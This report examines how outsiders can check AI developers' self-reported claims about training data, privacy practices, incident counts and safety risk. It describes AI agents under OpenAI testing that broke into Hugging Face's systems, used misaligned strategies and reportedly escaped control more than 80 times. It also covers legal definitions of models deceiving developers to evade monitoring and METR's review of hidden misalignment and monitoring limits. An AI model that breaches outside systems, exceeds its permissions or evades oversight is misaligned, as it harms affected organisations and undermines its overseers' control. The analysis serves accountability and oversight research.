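Tests for whether a text was in a model's training data have worked poorly on large models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested models whose training data is public and found that the methods barely beat chance in most settings. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried an approach that needs much more computation. They trained many models with and without particular texts to learn what difference a text makes, but the method still scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions. The score is the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. An outsider could not do this for GPT-6 Astra without something like OpenAI's data and computers. A developer's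 claim that it did not train on somebody's blog is therefore very hard to disprove by testing the model.

### Do lists of sources miss the point?

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there or how anyone could contest it. The consequential decisions come earlier, when engineers choose which pages a crawler visits first and which a filter discards. Research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. Two developers could both truthfully list Common Crawl as a source and still have very different training data.

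The filings support Orr on this point. OpenAI and xAI both wrote that they filtered their data "for quality and safety", without explaining what counts as quality. The developers are partly at fault, since California does require them to describe how they cleaned their data and why. OpenAI replied that it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve "performance and accuracy".

Rights holders who want to be paid need a list of what a developer trained on, and a description of how it filtered the data doesn't help them. Kadrey and his fellow authors could base their claim on a dataset that Meta had named, and the *Bartz* settlement depended on a list of about 480,000 works in which authors could look up their own. Site owners need a crawler's name before they can block it. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a site missing from the published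 list, but this is voluntary. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that an OpenAI representative told California lawmakers they should not require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data.

Orr's questions matter more to someone studying why a model handles Breton badly or repeats a stereotype. The EU's Model Documentation Form covers some of what that person would want to know, but independent researchers have no right to see the completed forms.

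## Privacy answers and how they have been checked

Outsiders have checked privacy answers more often than most other self-reports. In Britain, a regulator with legal powers has questioned the largest AI developers about personal data. Researchers have also compared thousands of privacy labels, which app developers fill in themselves, with the data the apps send.

### The British regulator's programme

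The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom. It published a list of questions for developers and users of generative AI in April 2023 and began a five-part consultation in January 2024, according to its *Information Commissioner's Office response to the consultation series on generative AI*. The consultation received more than 200 responses. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), the ICO reported finding "a serious lack of transparency, especially in relation to training data".

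In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and xAI. Apple, Microsoft and Cohere had declined to write reports for the 2025 Transparency Index, and DeepSeek had ignored the Future of Life Institute's surveys, but the ICO could still examine them because a regulator does not need a company's consent.

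The ICO looked at five topics, according to Jameson's *Mind the gap*: transparency, lawful basis, people's rights over their data, whether models themselves contain personal data, and "special category" data, such as information about health, religion or sexuality. A lawful basis is a company's legal ground for using personal data. According to Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, developers must identify a lawful basis, explain their practices, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The last requirement is stricter than what most questionnaires ask for, because a developer can't meet it just by stating that it has safeguards.

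Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the ICO can demand information by formal notice, and a company that knowingly or recklessly gives a false answer commits a crime. The ICO can also inspect how a company handles data and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for serious violations. But the ICO describes its work with the ten companies other than xAI as "engagement". A developer answering an informal enquiry knows that a formal one could follow, so its answer deserves more trust than a reply to a campaign group, but less than a reply to a formal notice.

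### What changed and what companies promised

The ICO published the results on 8 October 2026 in *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. It announced that ten developers "have made, or committed to make" changes. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives an example of a completed change and an example of a promised one.

Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products but whose data it may hold. The policy, which is public, now explains the separate purposes for which the company uses personal data while developing a model.

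Apple has promised to update its privacy documentation and its Legitimate Interests Assessment, an internal document in which a company weighs its reasons for using people's data against their interests. The new versions are to describe why Apple processes training data, its safety measures and the filters that exclude some material. Companies don't have to publish these assessments, so the ICO may be able to confirm that Apple has updated its assessment, but the public cannot.

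Both examples concern what companies write down. They don't show that either company now collects less personal data or filters it better. Clearer documents are a reasonable remedy, since the ICO's complaint in 2024 was about transparency. But the examples don't fully support the opening claim in Stan's article that the developers "have changed how they handle personal data". Privacy Laws & Business lists the other eight as companies that have made changes, although the ICO's phrase would also fit a company that had only promised to make them. Some of the commitments involve tougher assessments of safeguards, which could affect practice more directly.

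The ICO had earlier got some companies to change their conduct. Its *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) credits the regulator's work with changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and mentions stopping the use of data until organisations could meet their legal obligations. LinkedIn suspended training on its UK members' data in September 2024. Meta paused a plan to train on British Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024, and resumed it three months later with a simpler form for objecting. Users could see the new form, but they could not check for themselves that either company had stopped training. The ICO adds that an estimated 18 million people in the UK use AI and will benefit, but they are a different group from the people whose data these changes protected.

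The public sees the regulator's account of the outcome and whatever documents the companies choose or are obliged to publish. British law generally forbids ICO staff from disclosing what they learn about an identifiable business, including its replies, without lawful authority. This secrecy probably makes companies more candid, but it also prevents readers from comparing Google's reply with Meta's, as they can with the Hiroshima reports. The ICO says it is monitoring progress against the commitments. If it later names the companies that kept their commitments and those that didn't, readers will have information that neither the Transparency Index nor the Hiroshima framework provides.

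xAI is missing from the list of ten because the ICO paused its supervision after opening formal investigations into xAI and X. These examine how the companies processed personal data in connection with the Grok chatbot, and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos. They were still under way in October. xAI's absence therefore doesn't show that it refused to make changes, and the investigations may eventually bring out more than the supervision would have.

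The regulator has since taken a similar approach to AI agents. On 2 December 2026 it said that OpenAI had agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme for "dots", always-on assistants that can read a user's email and calendar once the user connects them. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* calls the scheme "lighter than it sounds" and notes that the ICO had used almost the same words about Meta's Muse agent a week earlier.

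### When the law has no clear answer

The ICO acknowledges that "current foundation model training practices present technical challenges" for complying with UK data protection law, and it has raised the problem with the government. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO has taken positions in its report on how developers can lawfully use special category data and whether a model may contain personal data.

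Special category data illustrates the difficulty. The law allows its use only under listed conditions, and Jameson writes that none of them fits model development neatly. But a developer that copies large parts of the web will probably collect somebody's medical history. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, accepts in draft guidelines that even a developer with filters can't always tell beforehand whether it will collect such data. The board would tolerate incidental collection case by case if the processing resembles a search engine's, the collection is unintentional, the developer could not easily have foreseen it, and the developer takes steps to avoid spreading the data.

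Deletion is just as difficult, and the ICO accepts that nobody has settled how people can get their details removed from a model already trained on them (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). This matters in practice because, the ICO warns, the training data that outsiders extract from models may include email signatures and passwords.

These gaps in the law affect which questions are useful in a questionnaire. A developer can truthfully answer yes to "Can people have their data deleted?" if it removes old chats from a user's account. It might also remove them from the training data for its next model, but the current model could still reproduce a phone number it learned from them. It would be better to ask separately about the account, the training data and the finished model, and to accept "we don't know how" for the last one, since that tells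 the reader more than a "yes" to the general question.

The technical difficulty doesn't excuse every vague answer, however. Apple doesn't need a breakthrough in machine learning to describe its filters.

### How researchers checked app labels

App privacy labels are the closest thing to a large experiment on privacy questionnaires. Apple introduced them in December 2020 and Google followed in 2022. Before listing an app, a developer fills in a short form saying which kinds of data the app collects, such as location or contacts, and why. The store turns the answers into a label that customers can read before downloading the app. The stores leave it to developers to answer accurately.

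Researchers can test many of these answers without the developer's help. The usual method is to:

1. put recognisable data on a test phone, such as an invented contact and a chosen location
2. route the phone's internet traffic through a computer that can decrypt it
3. open the app, and either leave it alone or let software tap through its screens
4. search the outgoing traffic for the planted data, and note which companies receive it
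5. compare the findings with the label

Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, used the simplest method: they opened iPhone apps without interacting with them and looked for 18 planted pieces of data. Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, examined iPhone apps before and after Apple's privacy changes, with particular attention to apps labelled as collecting no data.

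*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) checked the stated purposes of data use as well as the types of data. The researchers ran the apps automatically, captured their traffic and examined which parts of the code had sent it. If a label lists an identifier as used only to make the app's features work, but an advertising component sends that identifier to an advertising company, the label is probably wrong. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) later tested Google's labels through automated use of Android apps.

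*See No Evil* (2023), by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, is often cited alongside these studies. It compared the Google labels of 20 popular free apps and 20 popular paid ones with the apps' own privacy policies, but did not measure what the apps send.

| Study | Store | Compared the label with | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | Apple | Data sent with nobody touching the app | 1,687 apps | At least 276 (16%) sent undeclared data |
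| Kollnig and colleagues | Apple | Tracking code and traffic at first launch | Apps claiming to collect no data | About 80% contained tracking code, and over two-thirds contacted a known tracking domain |
| Xiao and colleagues | Apple | Data sent in automated use, and its likely purpose | 5,102 apps | About two-thirds had a mismatch |
| Mozilla | Google | The app's privacy policy | 40 apps | 31 rated "Poor" or "Needs Improvement" |
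| Arkalakis and colleagues | Google | Data collected and shared in automated use | Almost 5,000 apps | 81% misrepresented their practices |

The rates run from 16% to 81% largely because the studies counted different things. Koch and colleagues never signed in or pressed a button, so they missed any data an app sends only after those steps, and their figure is a minimum. Xiao and colleagues also counted apps that declared the data but gave the wrong purpose or left one out. The table suggests that wrong labels were common in both stores and that researchers found more errors when they used the apps more thoroughly, but not that Google's labels are five times worse than Apple's.

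Mozilla compared apps' privacy labels with their privacy policies and found discrepancies. The labels for TikTok and Twitter, for example, denied sharing data with third parties, while their policies described sharing it with advertisers. Either one of the two documents is misleading or they use "sharing" in different senses, and the comparison doesn't show which. Google reasonably objected that company-wide policies cover many products, whereas a label covers one app. A company's policy may mention location because of its maps service, and the label for its calculator app would still be right to leave location out.

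### False answers and misunderstood questions

A mismatch doesn't show that a developer lied, because the forms use ordinary words in unusual ways and a developer who skips the definitions can easily get them wrong. Under Apple's definition, an app "collects" data only if the data leaves the phone and the developer or its partners can access it for longer than they need to answer the request. A weather app doesn't collect a user's location if its server deletes the location as soon as it returns the forecast. Google's definition of "sharing" leaves out transfers to companies that process the data on the developer's behalf.

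These definitions also limit the researchers, who can see a location leave the phone but not how long the recipient keeps it. Some of the labels counted as mismatches in the table may therefore be correct under Apple's definition, especially where the app needed the data for a feature. A mismatch is much stronger evidence of an incorrect label when the recipient is an advertising network, which has little use for an identifier it does not keep.

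*Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (Li, Reiman and colleagues, 2022) gives the best evidence of honest mistakes. The researchers watched 12 iPhone developers fill in privacy labels for their own apps. Some left out data they collected, but some also declared data they did not collect, which a developer trying to deceive customers would have no reason to do.

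Many developers also don't know what data their apps send, because they add ready-made components for advertising or counting users that transmit data of their own. But Arkalakis and colleagues traced discrepancies to the app's own code in 41% of cases, and developers should know what their own code does.

A few wrong answers are hard to explain as confusion. In January 2021, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested a game called Satisfying Slime Simulator, which was labelled "Data Not Collected", and found it sending information to Facebook, Google and others. A developer might misjudge which of several boxes fits an identifier, but one who claims to collect nothing should at least do a quick check. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone did, and none of these studies measured intent. Whether a wrong label is a mistake or a lie matters less to customers choosing an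 app, who are misled either way, than to whoever writes the form, because clearer definitions would reduce mistakes but not lies.

The rates don't apply directly to frontier developers. Many of the apps came from small companies without a lawyer, while OpenAI and Google have privacy departments. But their systems are also far larger, and the person who fills in the form may know little about what happens to a chat after it reaches the servers.

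### Which AI privacy claims outsiders can test

The same methods work on chatbot apps, but only for some claims.

| Claim | What an outsider can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "The app does not upload your contacts" | Plant a contact and look for it in the traffic | What the app does in situations nobody tested |
| "We do not send your chats to advertisers" | Check whether the app or website sends them directly | Anything the developer's servers pass on later |
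| "Training on your chats is off by default" | Open a new account and look at the setting | Whether the setting controls every copy |
| "We delete chats after 30 days" | Ask for a copy of one's data after that time | Backups, and copies the company fails to mention |
| "Staff read chats only after a safety alert" | Nothing | The access records |
| "We do not train on your chats" | Try to extract planted text from the model | Any training that left no memorised text behind |

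A traffic test is useful when sending the data would itself break the promise. Most chatbots have to send the user's words to the developer's servers to produce a reply, so seeing a prompt leave the phone doesn't show a researcher what happens to it next. A prompt going to an unexpected company is more revealing. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud business affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance, without users' consent. Outsiders can detect such a transfer if the app sends the data directly. If DeepSeek's own servers had forwarded the prompts, outsiders would have needed the regulator to find out.

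Retention is hard to test because a deleted chat and a hidden one look the same to the user. OpenAI's policy was to erase deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered the company to preserve them. The delete button looked the same afterwards, and no test of the app could have revealed the change. Users learned of it from news coverage and from OpenAI's announcement in June. The duty to keep new chats ended that September.

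Answers about staff access are even harder to check. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had watched thousands of recordings of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms. The cameras gave their owners no sign of it. The agency also alleged that Ring had used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent. Ring disputed the allegations but paid $5.8 million to settle. Customers of an AI developer similarly cannot tell whether its promise about who can read their chats is true. Checking it would require access to properly kept records of who had read them.

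### Rankings based on privacy policies

Several companies rank chatbots by privacy, and their rankings get a lot of press coverage. In 2025, Incogni, which sells a service for removing personal data from the internet, ranked nine AI platforms on 11 criteria, relying mainly on privacy policies and other published material. Mistral's Le Chat came first and Meta AI last. The same year, the VPN company Surfshark counted the types of data listed in Apple's privacy labels and found 22 for Google's Gemini and ten for ChatGPT.

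A ranking of this kind is only as accurate as the documents it uses. Any errors in the labels carry over into Surfshark's count, so a cautious developer that declares too much will rank below one that declares too little. A ranking based on policies can also place two developers differently when they do the same thing. If both train only on chats that users have marked as unhelpful, but one says exactly that and the other writes that it "may use your content to improve our services", the second will probably rank lower.

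Conversely, two developers that make the same strict promise will receive the same mark even if only one keeps it. A company can also rise in a ranking by rewriting its policy. For example, Anthropic's new explanation of why it uses non-users' data should earn it a better mark for clarity.

Policy rankings are useful because users and regulators can hold a company to what its policy promises. Someone deciding where to type a medical question has good reason to prefer a firm commitment to a vague one. But the table ranks only what companies promise. Mistral, ranked first by Incogni, scored only 18 out of 100 in the Transparency Index that year. Both results can be right, because a company can make strong promises to its users and still disclose very little about how it builds its models.

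## Questions about incidents

Questions about incidents ask a developer what went wrong and how often. The number a developer reports depends on how many incidents it had, how many of those it noticed, and which ones it chose to count, so numbers from different developers are hard to compare.

### How the worse developer can report less

Suppose two developers honestly answer "How many incidents did you have last year?" Developer A had 100 and detected 80% of them, so it reports 80. Developer B had twice as many, 200, but detected only 20% of them, so it reports 40 and appears to have had half as many as A.

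A reader who knew the detection rates could correct the figures by dividing 80 by 0.8 and 40 by 0.2. But B probably doesn't know its own rate, because it can't count the incidents it missed. If B improves, the number it reports may go up. For example, if it cuts its incidents from 200 to 150 the next year and detects 60% of them, it will report 90, more than double the previous year's figure.

Developers can estimate their detection rate by staging incidents and seeing how many their monitoring catches. They can also compare two ways of finding real incidents. Say B's monitoring found 40 incidents, users and outside researchers reported 30, and six were on both lists. So the monitoring caught 20% of the incidents that outsiders reported. If it also caught 20% of all incidents, the total would be 40 divided by 0.2, or 200. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, but both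 will tend to include the most obvious incidents, so the true total is probably higher.

An answer of "none" may mean that no incidents occurred, that the developer noticed none, or that it noticed some but didn't count them. If a developer has five incidents and a 20% chance of detecting each, it will miss all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With an 80% chance, it will miss all five about one time in 3,000.

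What counts as an incident also varies widely. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives 2025 figures for two public trackers. The AI Incident Database, a research project, had collected 1,140 incidents in total, while a mostly automated OECD tracker was adding about 330 reports a month. The database's editors select incidents individually, whereas the OECD's tracker groups news reports and includes hazards that have not yet caused harm. Two developers' incident counts could differ in the same way if one counted every successful attempt to bypass its safeguards and the other counted only injuries.

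### What companies tell investors

Researchers can avoid relying on a company's own count by starting with incidents that outsiders have recorded, then looking for them in the company's reports. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, did this with the filings that American listed companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their method was to:

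1. take the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated between 2019 and 2026
2. match the organisations that developed or used each system to a US-listed company, or to a listed parent that owned them at the time, which left 307 incidents at 21 companies
3. search the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the next 12 months, using terms for the event, the technology and the harm
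4. record the most specific disclosure they found

They found that companies had identified only four of the 307 incidents. For three more, a filing reported a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. For 278, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they contained nothing related.

Even the general language covered both the type of technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. For example, a company whose chatbot had given dangerous advice might have warned investors about chatbots or about harm to users, but not about chatbots harming users.

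Most of the incidents that companies disclosed had large financial or legal consequences. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its driverless car company. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content appeared in a filing, even in a description of a lawsuit.

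As Chincholikar and Chawla note, this doesn't show that the companies broke the law. Securities law requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's bad advice rarely affects Alphabet's profits. Chincholikar and Chawla also searched only three types of filing, so they would have missed an incident that a company described only on its blog or in a call with investors.

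The sample has other limits. The database relies on media coverage, so it misses failures that stayed inside a company. The researchers also excluded 243 incidents involving private companies, a group that would include OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents. A second coder disagreed with the first on all three of the lawsuit cases, but the main result hardly depends on them. The researchers also read every relevant filing for 40 randomly chosen incidents, without relying on search terms, and found no missed disclosures.

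*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that combined three databases, found a similar figure, with companies themselves having reported fewer than 2% of 1,901 incidents. The two studies share a database, so they are not fully independent.

Allmendinger and colleagues also found that, for half of the incidents, the company had not warned investors about the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next filing. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, for example, but not when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80% the same month. Investors can learn from these filings which failures might cost the company money, but anyone who wants to know whom its systems have harmed needs another source.

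### What the law requires

Several laws now require developers to report some incidents to governments.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour reports a suitable authority such as the police |
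| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary Code of Practice sets limits of two to 15 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

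Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same effective date for the New York law and a similar law in Illinois. Wilson Sonsini gives 72 hours as the deadline in both states.

California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

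1. someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; the law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

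New York and Illinois use the same definition. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. A government would probably hear about a disaster on that scale without a reporting law. Arnold and Llerena would rather have developers report surprising events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was hurt.

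The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, have a separate reporting duty. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that these providers' reports go to market surveillance authorities and not to the public.

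California's reports are also confidential. Developers and members of the public submit them through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the law exempts them from public records requests. A report must include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 1 January 2027 it must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. In early December 2026 the first summary was not yet due, so the public had no official count of the reports.

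SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban applies wherever a company makes the statement, so it could cover an answer in the Future of Life Institute's survey. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which would probably protect a developer that undercounted its incidents because of poor monitoring.

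Only the attorney general can sue for a violation, and only large developers face a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company in that group, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine is a much stronger deterrent because it is 3% of worldwide turnover or more.

### One incident, several disclosures

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Little of the public record of the incident came from mandatory reports.

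| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | To whom | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The public | An autonomous AI agent had breached its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The public | The agents ran on its models, one of them unreleased, during an internal test |
| 10 August | California's Office of Emergency Services | State legislators | The incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 |
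| Late August | OpenAI | The public | A detailed report on the failures behind the breach |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups | The public | An outside investigation, with limits agreed with OpenAI |
| By 16 November | OpenAI, according to the state | California's attorney general | It had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, disclosed it first. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May.

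Arnold and Llerena argued in July that the state laws probably did not cover the incident. Nobody was hurt, so only the category for deceptive models could apply, and it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Office of Emergency Services reached the same conclusion about the threshold. Any report to the EU's AI Office would have been confidential.

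According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed the law before asking the state to strengthen it. At the hearing on 10 August, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI also changed its description of the incident. On its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer did not intend, to solve hard tasks. If a questionnaire had included separate questions about security breaches and misaligned models, OpenAI could have moved the same event from one answer to the other within weeks.

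Anthropic and Meta later publicised cases in which their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. Before these cases became public, outsiders could not tell whether the companies had had no incidents or had not disclosed them.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its unfair competition law. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, some public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected.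 It also said every major AI lab had identified the same problem. The court has not yet ruled, but the public learned of the figure of more than 80 only because an official with legal powers had asked and then sued.

### Asking for a process, a count or a case

Many questionnaires ask whether a developer has a process for handling or reporting incidents. A "yes", as with the OECD's question about incident reports, doesn't show whether anyone has used the process or what happened when they did. OpenAI could have answered yes both on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's announcement, and a week later. Still, a "no" would be worth knowing, and a written process at least gives employees somewhere to take a problem.

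A count is more specific, but readers need to know what counts as an incident. If the state applied its reading of SB 53 to the other cases too, OpenAI could have lost control of its agents more than 80 times in a year without having a reportable incident. It would also help to know how many incidents the developer found itself and how many it learned of from outsiders, because a developer that usually hears about incidents from the people affected probably misses many others.

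Case descriptions reveal the most. Arnold and Llerena list what they wanted to know about the Hugging Face breach, including:

- how OpenAI detected it, and how long that took
- how quickly OpenAI alerted those affected
- whether similar incidents had occurred earlier and should have served as a warning
- how much effort it took to stop the breach
- what safeguards OpenAI would add before it resumed testing

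Outsiders can check some of these answers. For example, Hugging Face knows when OpenAI contacted it and could object if OpenAI gave a different date. The details also help readers judge how serious an incident was, whereas a total number of incidents counts a brief lapse in a test the same as an attack on another company. SB 53's short form covers almost none of this information, so even a mandatory report might have left most of the questions unanswered.

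Case descriptions can also mislead, because a developer can choose the ones that make it look competent. If the developer reports the total number of incidents too, readers can at least see how many it left out.

### The case for confidential reports

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details before it shares or publishes the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does regulate airlines, generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. These protections encourage pilots to admit, for example, that they misheard an instruction and nearly hit another plane, so that others can learn from the mistake before it causes a crash.

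Supporters want something similar for AI. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the Future Society, a non-profit group, has proposed a national database where companies could report incidents. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, at Stanford, argue that many risks become apparent only after a model's release, so testing beforehand cannot replace incident reports. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has run a confidential scheme for sharing information about AI incidents since April 2025.

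If developers A and B both publish their counts, A looks worse because it monitors its systems better, and it could improve its public record by monitoring them less. Confidential reports remove that incentive. OpenAI's experience may also discourage developers from being open, since the figure it gave California's attorney general ended up in a lawsuit against it.

But secrecy has disadvantages for the public. A hospital choosing between A and B could not find out which had more incidents, and people harmed by a system might never learn that its developer had seen the same failure before. Outsiders could not correct a false or incomplete report, or ask questions the authorities had missed. Arnold and Llerena support confidentiality for trade secrets, but they also say that public discussion among outside experts improved everyone's understanding of the Hugging Face breach. There is also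 some evidence that publicity improves safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. NASA receives reports from many pilots, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so a detailed account of an unusual failure could easily identify the company. California's office may have to make its annual summary so vague that other developers learn little from it.

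Aviation keeps some reports confidential, but when an airliner crashes, American investigators publish a report that names the airline. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public and journalists. Confidentiality makes most sense for near misses that a developer caught itself, because nobody else may find out about them. It is much harder to justify when a system has broken into another company, because that company already knows about the breach and can announce it, as Hugging Face did.

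## What outside reviewers found behind companies' statements

Some developers let outside reviewers read evidence the public never sees. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety statements in this way. Researchers without such access can still compare a company's current policy with its earlier versions.

### A risk that was probably low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers several ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, including through misalignment. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. The argument for "low" has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards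 would probably limit the harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR kept all its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

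The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the July 2026 models was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This gives little reassurance about later models, which will be more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

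METR's reviewers also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The report has a long appendix on how the company monitors its models' work inside the company, including a passage on the limitations. The reviewers based their view on examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Even someone who read the whole public report carefully would probably have come away too confident in the monitoring. That reader can't check METR's judgment because the examples are still private.

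### How fast AI was speeding up research

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic also wrote that AI was making its own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from other figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

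The public statement said "less than two", which was literally true, since the estimate was 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, which seems right because the public wording hid how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

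METR published its own estimate the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

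Readers can examine part of the evidence. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

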